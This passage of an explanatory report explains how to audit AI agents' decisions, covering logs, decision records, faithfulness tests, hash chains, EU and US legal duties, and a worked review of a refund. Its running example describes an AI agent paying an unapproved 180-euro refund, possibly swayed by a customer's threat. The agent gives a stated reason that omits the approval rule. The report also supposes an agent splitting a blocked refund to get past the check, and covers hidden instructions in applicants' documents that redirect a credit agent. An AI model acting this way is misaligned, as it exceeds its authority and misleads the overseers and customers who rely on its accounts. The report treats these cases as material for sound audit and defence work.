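Gaps in a log can also hide what led up to an action. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a human's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them. The same would be true if the payment system had blocked the 180-euro refund, the agent had tried again with two refunds of 90 euros, and the log contained only the second attempt.

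Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy requires a field that no relevant entry contains, the verdict is undecidable, however many events the log holds. This follows almost directly from their definition, which is a little too strict. If the log contains an approval, the refund complies with the shop's rule whatever the amount was, but under the definition the verdict is still undecidable if the amount is missing. It is also not enough for each field to appear somewhere in the log, because the log might give the amount of one refund but not of another.

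To measure how useful a record is, they define the Structural Policy Decidability Rate (SPDR):

SPDR = policies with a verdict of comply or violate / all policies

Suppose the shop has five rules. Two require the agent to look up the order and to search the policy before a refund. The other three require that the refund not exceed the price, that delivery was within the last 30 days, and that refunds above 100 euros be approved. A log with only the names and times of tool calls is enough to decide the first two rules, so SPDR is 2/5, or 0.4. Adding arguments and results makes it possible to decide the price and delivery rules too, which raises SPDR to 0.8. The approval rule can't be decided until the log also records approvals.

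A high SPDR can therefore hide a gap in the rule that matters most. It also doesn't measure the agent's conduct. If the log included approvals, the headphones run would score 1.0 even though the agent broke a rule.

Nian and colleagues don't report an SPDR for any real system and haven't fully audited one. Their evidence is indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 64 percent of which concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They infer that projects with such weaknesses are unlikely to keep trustworthy records.

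A second test covered Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policies and writes a protected record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible compared with the seconds a language model often takes to respond. The test shows that good records needn't slow an agent down, but not that they would settle real disputes. The researchers acknowledge that all the tools came from their own group.

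### Recording the alternatives

A verdict of "violate" doesn't explain why the agent paid instead of escalating. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a record that covers such choices, called a decision artifact. It lists the request, the policies and their versions, the relevant context, the options considered, the option selected, the cause of each rejection and the ranking of the remaining options. For the headphones complaint, a simplified one might look like this:

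```
{"request": "resolve complaint, order 4471",
 "candidates": [
   {"tool": "issue_refund", "amount_eur": 180, "policy": "fail",
    "cause": "refund-approval v3: above 100 EUR, no approval"},
   {"tool": "escalate_to_human", "policy": "pass", "score": 2.0}],
 "selected": "escalate_to_human"}
```

In the original run, the refund agent chose its own tool, whereas in Chernov's prototype ordinary software makes the choice. It removes the options that violate a policy, ranks the rest and takes the top one, so the record can list the factors that decided the outcome. If a language model made the choice and then filled in the same form, the rejected options and causes would only be the model's stated reasons, which might not be what decided the choice.

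Chernov compared this record with the log of an admission controller, a program that receives one proposed action and accepts or rejects it. He asked six questions about ten decisions:

| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option served it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
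| Was there an option that complied with the policy? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor re-derive the decision? | Yes | No |

The decision artifact answered an average of 6.0 of the 6 questions, and the log answered 2.0. But Chernov chose the questions, and most of the ones the log could not answer concern a choice between options, which an admission controller never makes. The scores are therefore better evidence that the two records serve different purposes than that one is better.

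The last question is the most useful to an auditor. Using only the record, Chernov selected the highest-ranked option among those marked as passing and compared it with the system's actual selection. They matched in all ten cases. This confirms the final step of the decision but assumes that everything before it was correct. If the record wrongly included a manager's approval of the refund, the auditor would arrive at the same wrong decision as the system and find a match. The prototype's records were also incomplete, since they contained no context and included policy versions only in the text of a rejection.

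The tests used rules for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines, rather than a language model's tool calls, but they help show how hard it is to write real policies in checkable form. Chernov's original rule format, which compared one field with one value, could express only 3 of 49 published policies. After he extended it to cover lists, it could express 28. The prototype agreed with the published verdicts in all 42 cases he could encode and evaluate.

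The prototype still could not handle rules that require counting or adding, such as a limit on the total refunded per order. A second set of policies, written in the authorization language Cedar, exposed a more serious flaw. The prototype had assumed that anything not forbidden was allowed, whereas Cedar denies anything that no rule permits. Under the prototype's assumption, a shop that forgot to write its approval rule would get records showing every refund as compliant.

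### Testing the claims in an explanation

Fixed policies can't establish whether the 30-day limit influenced the agent, but software can test that claim separately. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* describes a method called FAX. A language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision and splits the draft into claims. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests that run the explained model on changed inputs. It marks each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. The final explanation keeps corroborated claims, drops or rewrites refuted ones, and omits inconclusive ones or states them as uncertain.

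Applied to the refund agent, the method would need different checks for different claims:

| Claim in the stated reason | Check |
|---|---|
| The headphones arrived nine days ago | Read the order record |
| They arrived damaged | Look for evidence beyond the customer's word; otherwise inconclusive |
| The agent paid because the order was within the 30-day limit | Rerun the agent many times with a delivery date 60 days back |
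| The agent was allowed to pay | Apply the approval rule to the record |

The researchers tested FAX on three computer-controlled players of Crafter, an open-world survival game, using 41 questions such as why a player made a pickaxe instead of a sword. They scored each explanation by having a language model derive five predictions from it about what the player would do in altered situations, then running the player to check them. On average, 46 percent of the predictions from FAX's explanations were right, compared with 20 percent for the best competing method.

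The testing accounted for most of this gain. Without it, the same procedure scored 17 percent, and asking the model to reflect on and rewrite its draft raised the score only to 18 percent. The untested explanations still scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.90 for informativeness, so a reviewer would have had no reason to suspect them.

More than half of the predictions from the tested explanations still failed. The predictions also came from the explanations, so modest claims could lead to easier tests. The study included no human readers and no tool-calling language models. Testing each claim about what caused an agent's call would take many reruns, and FAX already used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without the tests.

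FAX checks an explanation of a decision that a model has already made. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVER, a method that checks an agent's reasoning before it acts. SAVER generates several lines of reasoning, selects a varied subset and looks for steps with defects such as a missing assumption, an invalid precondition or a contradiction. It edits only the faulty steps and checks again until it finds no more defects.

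They measure the problem as

U = steps without enough support / all steps

where support can come from the task, the earlier steps or the evidence the agent has retrieved. Suppose the refund agent reasons that the order is nine days old, that the damage is confirmed, that the policy covers damage and that no approval is necessary. The customer's word doesn't confirm the damage, and the policy contradicts the last step, so U is 2/4. A successful audit would flag both steps before any money moved.

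SAVER checks whether the agent's reasoning is supported, although Yuan and colleagues call this faithfulness. The reasoning could pass every check even if the threat of a bad review determined the payment. Yuan and colleagues report consistent improvements in faithfulness on six question-answering and fact-checking benchmarks, but accuracy differed little from that of the best alternatives. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the right answer to 43.7 percent of questions with SAVER and 43.1 percent with a method in which several agents debate. Because the agent audits its own reasoning, it may overlook the same mistakes again.

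### Letting code apply the criteria

Instead of checking a reason after the model has written it, a developer can make the decision depend on it. The refund agent might fill in a short form before acting:

```
{"amount_eur": 180, "human_approved": false}
```

If the model then chooses the action itself, it may ignore the form. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using tasks in which a model first produces an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, and a fixed calculation then determines the right decision from it. For example, a chemistry grade is the sum of the points for each item on a marking scheme. The researchers changed the structure, asked the model to decide again and compared its new decision with the one the changed structure required.

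They compared two rates. The first, F_ID, is the share of cases in which the model's original decision agreed with its own structure. The second, F_Strong, is the share in which it agreed both before and after the change. The gap is

Δ = F_ID − F_Strong

If the refund agent's action fitted the original form in 80 of 100 complaints, but fitted both the original and the changed form in only 55, the gap between the two rates would be 0.25. A reviewer who saw only the original forms would overestimate how reliably the agent followed them.

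Across 12 open-weight models, the reported gaps average 0.18 for chemistry grading, 0.24 for both fact-checking and tracing code, and 0.07 for checking statements against tables. Larger models weren't always better. On the code task, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, agreed with its own trace in 74 percent of cases but with both versions in only 16 percent. It could probably work out the answer from the code without using the trace.

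Models also tended to follow a change that introduced an error more often than one that corrected an error. If a company lets staff edit an agent's checklist and an employee corrects "human_approved" from true to false, the agent might refund the money anyway.

Somov and colleagues then had code perform the final calculation for eight of the models. Each model passed its structure to a tool, whose output became the decision. The gap fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task. Some small models still made errors when passing on the structure, and Gemma-2 2B kept a gap of 0.26 on chemistry grading. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures for the gap before the tool was added. For Qwen3-1.7B on fact-checking, the gap is 0.17 in the main results but 0.62 in the comparison with the tool.

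The researchers attribute much of the original gap to models struggling with the calculation, though they think the models were bypassing the trace in the code task. The tool removes both problems, so we can't tell from its success which was more common. It worked better than instructions. Telling Qwen3-8B in the strongest terms to follow the structure raised F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.63 on chemistry grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking.

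For the refund, the code could be this short:

```
if amount_eur <= 100 or human_approved:
    issue_refund()
else:
    escalate_to_human()
```

The agent can no longer pay 180 euros when its form records no human approval. But it could still write "human_approved: true" because the customer threatened it, and the code would pay. The shop can prevent this by having the code read the amount from the order system and the approval from the approval system. The model would then supply only what requires reading the customer's message, such as whether she says the item is broken.

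Belief-desire-intention agents, like the one in Winikoff's coffee example, take this approach to its conclusion, because rules written by programmers determine all their actions. His algorithm builds explanations from three kinds of factor in those rules: the goals that an action served, the conditions that made it possible or ruled out alternatives, and the preferences that decided between the options still available. If the refund agent worked this way, part of its tree might be:

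```
resolve_complaint: take the first option whose condition holds
  1. issue_refund        if amount_eur <= 100 or human_approved
  2. escalate_to_human   if the complaint is still open
```

With a price of 180 euros and no approval, the first condition fails and the agent escalates. If asked why it escalated instead of refunding, the agent would cite the failed condition. This explanation is faithful as long as the algorithm reads the same tree and conditions that the agent used. It could still be factually wrong, for instance if the order system held the wrong price. If the programmers had forgotten the approval rule, the agent would issue the refund, and its explanation would correctly not mention approval.

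Language models are popular partly because nobody has to write such a tree for every complaint a customer might make. A shop could combine the two by using a model to interpret messages and rules to decide on payments, but only the part of the explanation that covers the rules would be faithful by design. Faithful explanations may still fail to help people. In Winikoff's experiment with human participants, explanations had no clear overall benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

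### Hash chains and missing entries

All these checks assume that the record is genuine. If an employee can change 180 euros to 90 in the log after a complaint, the approval rule will return "comply". A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short value, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find a different text with the same value. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

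hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

A toy version shows how this works. Let the entries be three refunds of 180, 40 and 75 euros. To get each hash, multiply the previous one by 31, add the amount and keep the last three digits, starting from zero:

| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | After changing 180 to 90 | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 90 | 090 |
| 2 | 40 | 620 | 40 | 830 |
| 3 | 75 | 295 | 75 | 805 |

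The change to the first entry alters every later hash. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 805 instead of the stored 295 and knows that someone has edited the log. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256 because, in the toy version, it is easy to find amounts that produce a chosen result.

Someone with full control of the log could edit the entry and replace all the later hashes. To detect this, the auditor needs a copy of the original final hash stored where the editor can't reach it, or a digital signature made with a key the editor doesn't have. Nian and colleagues rank records by their protection against tampering, from unprotected records to logs that only allow new entries, then hash-chained logs, and finally signed ones. Aegis both chains and signs its records. A signature added later protects a log only from that point on, because someone may have changed the log before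 it was signed.

Neither technique can show that an entry is missing if the system never wrote it. If the agent's software had failed to record the third refund, the chain would end at 620 and every hash would still be correct. A valid signature would confirm only that the log hadn't changed since someone signed it. To find the missing refund, the shop would have to compare the log with an independent source, such as its bank's list of payments. It could prevent most such gaps by having the payment software make each payment only after it has stored the entry.

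## Compliance review: legal duties and practice

The shop set its own approval rule for refunds, but companies that use agents can also have legal duties to keep logs, have people oversee their systems and explain some decisions to the people affected. None of the EU and US rules discussed here requires a reason for each tool call, but some require an accurate explanation of a decision about a person. A company that relies on its agent's stated reasons may breach these rules if the reasons are unfaithful.

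### Logs, oversight and explanations under the EU AI Act

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, and AI for the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. Providers develop a system, or have it developed, and supply it or put it into service under their own name. Deployers use a system under their own authority. A shop that builds its own agent can be both a provider and a deployer.

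Deciding on refunds for headphones probably isn't an Annex III use. But if the shop also lets its agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, it could come under the high-risk rules. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) point out in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that Annex III covers systems that evaluate creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud.

*Article 12* of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Even that list doesn't include reasons, and a log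 of the instalment agent's calls, arguments and results could probably serve the article's purposes without them.

Providers must keep these logs for at least six months under *Article 19*, and deployers have the same duty under *Article 26*, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records financial law already requires. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a model's developer returns only a summary of the reasoning text, the shop has no full text to keep. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short. For example, a customer who pays over two years may not dispute the terms until the second year.

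The duties that come closest to requiring an explanation layer concern what deployers and their staff need to understand. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limitations. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. A reason field would give the system this ability. A provider that finds the field often omits what influenced the agent should arguably disclose this in the instructions as a limitation.

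Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the people responsible must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company could use an agent's stated reasons to help its staff interpret the agent's behaviour, but a reason that is convincing and unfaithful could increase automation bias.

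*Article 86* lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It applies when the deployer bases the decision on output from an Annex III system, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a customer refused instalments could ask whether the agent made the decision or only advised a member of staff, and what the refusal was based on. The article doesn't mention the individual steps the software took.

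Most of these duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will assess compliance. The amendment left the wording of Articles 12 to 14 unchanged.

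It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in a different chapter from the other articles, and before the amendment it was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Even if that date still stands, the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in the chapter whose duties the EU postponed. A refused customer might therefore be unable to rely on that right before December 2027.

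One duty already applies to agents like the refund agent. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 providers have had to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one. The customer with the cracked headphones should know she is writing to an AI system, but this duty doesn't entitle her to the agent's reasons.

### The GDPR and the judgment in C-203/22

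Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them, in the form of "meaningful information about the logic involved". The right mainly applies to decisions under Article 22, which are made without meaningful human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects. As Guda and colleagues explain, the EU Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

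In February 2025, the court explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the automated process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the company claims some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

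Under this ruling, an explanation layer that listed forty tool calls with a sentence beside each would probably fail, even if every sentence were true, because the customer would have to work out which calls mattered. A plausible account of how such decisions are usually made wouldn't be enough either, because the explanation has to cover what the company actually applied.

The court also suggested that a company might explain a decision by telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company could produce such an explanation by rerunning the agent on changed inputs. For example, the shop could tell a customer that the agent would have allowed instalments if she had owed 400 euros less. The shop can test that statement before sending it, unlike a reason the agent writes about itself.

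Before the AI Act was adopted, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, questioned how much the Act's right to an explanation would add if the GDPR already contained one. The court's judgment makes that question more pressing, since Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 may be most useful when a staff member makes the final decision based on an AI system's output, a situation Article 22 of the GDPR often doesn't cover.

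### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under the regulation, as quoted by Guda and colleagues, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". This comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, because a lender can't comply by giving a reason that would have justified the refusal but played no part in it.

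The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issued Regulation B in its present form, applied this rule to AI in a 2023 circular. The circular warned lenders that use complex models not to pick reasons from the regulation's sample list unless those reasons reflected the factors they had actually relied on. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025. According to Guda and colleagues, lenders must still give accurate reasons, because neither the withdrawal nor the amendments to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 removed that duty.

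Other US financial regulators have issued less guidance on agents. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced their long-standing guidance on managing model risk. Guda and colleagues report that the new version, SR 26-2, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves them to banks' general risk management. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, recommends guardrails that restrict what agents can do in its 2026 oversight report, and reminds firms that they remain responsible for decisions that generative AI influences. Guda and colleagues call the guardrails mandatory, but the report is guidance and doesn't create new rules.

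Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, is also voluntary. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can access and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval.

These rules and recommendations differ in what they ask a company to record or explain:

| Rule or guidance | Status in October 2026 | What a company has to record, explain or control |
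|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 for Annex III systems | Events in the system's operation |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding from December 2027 for Annex III systems | How to interpret the output, override it and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Binding, but practical starting date unclear | The system's role and the main elements of a decision |
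| GDPR, Article 15 | Binding now | The procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data |
| Regulation B | Binding now | The specific reasons for refusing credit |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Guidance | Restrictions on what agents can do |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance that excludes agents | Nothing specific to agents |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Limits on access and points for human approval |

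### A decision about a person and a step in software

Suppose a customer asks to pay for a 600-euro laptop in instalments. The agent fetches her credit report, searches the lending policy and calls a tool that refuses the request. It may have fetched the report only because its prompt required that step first. Citing the prompt would then explain the call faithfully but be useless to the customer, who wants to know what counted against her.

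A faithful explanation of the last call could be just as unhelpful. If the agent refused because her score was 580 and the policy required 600, "the score was below 600" is the cause of the tool call, but she still wouldn't know what lowered her score. To give her the reason for the decision, the shop would have to trace the score back through an earlier step to the data about her.

Only some steps therefore matter to the legal explanation. The shop can usually ignore why the agent fetched the credit report before searching the policy, but it must consider any call that supplied a fact the refusal depended on or changed how the agent weighed those facts.

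An unfaithful reason can mislead both the customer and an auditor. Say the agent's stated reason for the refusal is that her income is too low for her existing debts. The shop reruns the application 50 times in each of three versions:

| Version of the application | Refusals out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50 |
| Income doubled | 49 |
| Record of an earlier returned order deleted | 6 |

The returned order, not her income, evidently caused most of the refusals. A customer who believed the stated reason might spend a year paying off her debts, apply again and be refused again. An auditor who checked her income against the lending policy might find that the policy allowed a refusal on that ground, and pass the case. If the shop were a US lender, its letter to her would probably violate Regulation B, because the letter would not accurately describe the factor the agent had considered.

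The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. In this example, the customer could bring payslips to prove that her income was higher than the shop believed, but this would make almost no difference. She would have no reason to mention that the returned laptop had been faulty.

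The cause can also come from outside the company. Guda and colleagues describe how an applicant's document might contain text that an agent treats as an instruction, which would change the outcome without appearing among the reasons. The lender would then send a letter with inaccurate reasons before anyone knew about the interference. It would need a way to find the affected decisions afterwards, as well as trying to prevent such attacks.

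### Logs that nobody could match to a case

Guda and colleagues base their paper on a system of AI agents that checked the identities of applicants for a US consumer credit product. A coordinating agent directed others that verified documents, retrieved credit data and applied the company's policies. Previously, staff and fixed rules handled roughly 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished on the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers, who completed them within a week.

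The system logged its tool calls from the start, and the logs were good enough for debugging. But they didn't contain the case identifier the company used for its decisions, so an auditor who started from a refused application couldn't reliably find the document searches and policy checks behind the refusal.

The shop's records could have the same problem. Suppose the agent handled two complaints at once and left this log:

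```
14:02:07  lookup_order   order 4471
14:02:08  lookup_order   order 5120
14:02:09  policy_search  "refund damaged item"
14:02:11  issue_refund   order 4471, 180 EUR
14:02:12  issue_refund   order 5120, 60 EUR
```

Four of the five entries have an order number, so a reviewer can match them to the complaints. The policy search has none. The reviewer can't tell whether the agent had read the approval rule before it paid the 180 euros, or had only read it while dealing with the other customer. Adding a case identifier settles this:

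```
14:02:07  case A17  lookup_order   order 4471
14:02:08  case A18  lookup_order   order 5120
14:02:09  case A17  policy_search  "refund damaged item"
14:02:11  case A17  issue_refund   order 4471, 180 EUR
14:02:12  case A18  issue_refund   order 5120, 60 EUR
```

The credit company made the identifier compulsory for every tool call and stored it with every response. According to Guda and colleagues, its internal auditors could then reconstruct all the calls in a given case from the identifier alone. But the company first had to change, retest and revalidate every existing tool, because none had been built to accept an identifier. A company still designing its tools can avoid most of this work. Unlike a reason field, the identifier should come from the surrounding software, so that the model can't get it wrong.

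Another failure shows why a faithful reason may not be enough. The company's compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but no one had yet approved the new policy for the agents' document store. The agents therefore kept retrieving the old version and imposing the check on these applicants. If an agent had explained that the policy required the check, the explanation could have been faithful and would have matched the document in the log. Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed.

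The company's records now include the identifier, version and retrieval time of each policy document, so an auditor can compare the version used with the one in force. However, the paper gives conflicting accounts of the approval step. In one place the step is part of the remedy introduced after the failure, and in another the wait for approval caused the failure.

Guda and colleagues also describe an algorithm that checks a case's record before the decision takes effect. Among other things, it looks for gaps in the sequence of events, tool calls outside the agent's permissions, and outdated policies. If anything is missing or wrong, the case goes to a person. Guda and colleagues prove that a case passes exactly when it meets all their conditions, but the proof assumes that no tool can run outside the system's control and that the data on permissions and policies are correct. They acknowledge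 that a complete record can still contain a wrong decision.

The list of factors recorded with each decision is the weak point for explanations. If a language model writes that list, it is another stated reason. Guda and colleagues propose comparing the recorded factors with those the policy calls for, and claim that this will expose any hidden instruction that led the agent away from the policy. But the comparison works only if the recorded factors are the ones that produced the outcome. An agent that obeyed a hidden instruction to approve an applicant could record "sufficient income" and pass the comparison, unless someone also checked the income.

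The deployment is a rare example of auditors examining agents' records in a regulated business, but the evidence is self-reported. The records are confidential, and the paper doesn't report how many cases the auditors examined. The same team has published a reference implementation, which runs only on synthetic data.

### Reviewing the refund

Suppose an internal auditor at the shop comes across the 180-euro refund. She begins by collecting the evidence. TechTarget, a technology publisher, distinguishes an audit trail, which records that something happened, from a decision trail, which also preserves the evidence available, the policy that applied and what any human reviewer saw. For the refund, she would need:

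- the run record and the agent's stated reason
- the version of the refund policy in force that day
- the prompt, the settings and the list of tools the agent could call
- the approval system's entries
- the bank's list of payments

The last two come from outside the agent, so she can use them to check its account. She would then work through each claim that her report might contain. Here the approval system records every refund above the limit, including those for which nobody requested approval:

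| Claim | Log | Policy check | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunded 180 euros | Shows the call and its result; the bank's list confirms the payment | Not needed | Adds nothing |
| The refund met the 30-day deadline | Shows delivery nine days earlier | Complies | Agrees, but isn't needed as evidence |
| The headphones were damaged | Shows only the customer's claim | Undecidable | Asserts it without evidence |
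| The agent had retrieved the approval rule | Shows the search result before the payment | Not needed | Doesn't mention the rule |
| Nobody approved the refund | Contains no approval; the approval system confirms this | Violates | Doesn't mention approval |
| The threat of a bad review led to the payment | Shows the threat, but not its effect | Can't test this | Doesn't mention the threat |

The log and the approval system are enough for the main finding, that the agent broke the approval rule, whatever reason it gave.

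The stated reason is still useful as a lead. It describes the damage as a fact, so the auditor might check whether the agent regularly treats customers' claims as confirmed. It also leaves out the approval rule, which the agent had just retrieved. She could test whether the agent ignored the rule, but the omission alone doesn't show that it did, because a model can leave out a factor that influenced it.

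To find out whether the threat affected the agent's decision, she would have to replay the conversation repeatedly with and without it, using the same model version, prompt and tool settings. If the agent paid far more often with the threat, she could report that threats make unapproved refunds more likely, but not that this one caused the payment.

The wording of her report matters because later readers may see only that. A careless version would be:

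> The agent refunded the order because the headphones were damaged and the customer was within the 30-day limit. It failed to obtain approval.

The first sentence turns the agent's stated reason into a finding. A better version keeps them apart:

> The agent refunded 180 euros without the required approval. It had retrieved the approval rule before paying. The agent cited damage and the 30-day limit as its reasons. The damage is unconfirmed, and we have not established whether either factor led to the payment.

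The auditor should also ask why the payment was possible. The shop's payment software accepted a refund above 100 euros without checking for an approval, so the limit depended entirely on the agent following its instructions. Guda and colleagues report that auditors at the credit company similarly objected to agents' accounts having permissions that no task required, although nobody had misused them. The shop's missing control would have been a problem even if the agent had never paid an unapproved refund.

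If the shop replies that its staff oversee the agent, she should ask for evidence of that too. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. The shop would have to name the person responsible and show what authority they had, what would prompt them to intervene and what they did when the agent behaved abnormally. A rule that a human must approve large refunds provides little oversight if the requests never reach staff.

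To find similar cases, she can search the bank's payments for refunds above 100 euros, including refunds on the same order that total more than that, and check them against the approval system. Searching the stated reasons would be much less reliable, since there was nothing about approval in the reason given for the headphones refund.

The shop can then correct the payment software and test it by submitting an unapproved refund of 180 euros, then two refunds of 90 euros on one order. If the software blocks the 180-euro refund and the second 90-euro refund, the auditor can close the finding about the missing control. The auditor can leave open the question of whether threats influence the agent, because such influence would also affect refunds below the limit, which the agent may still pay without approval.
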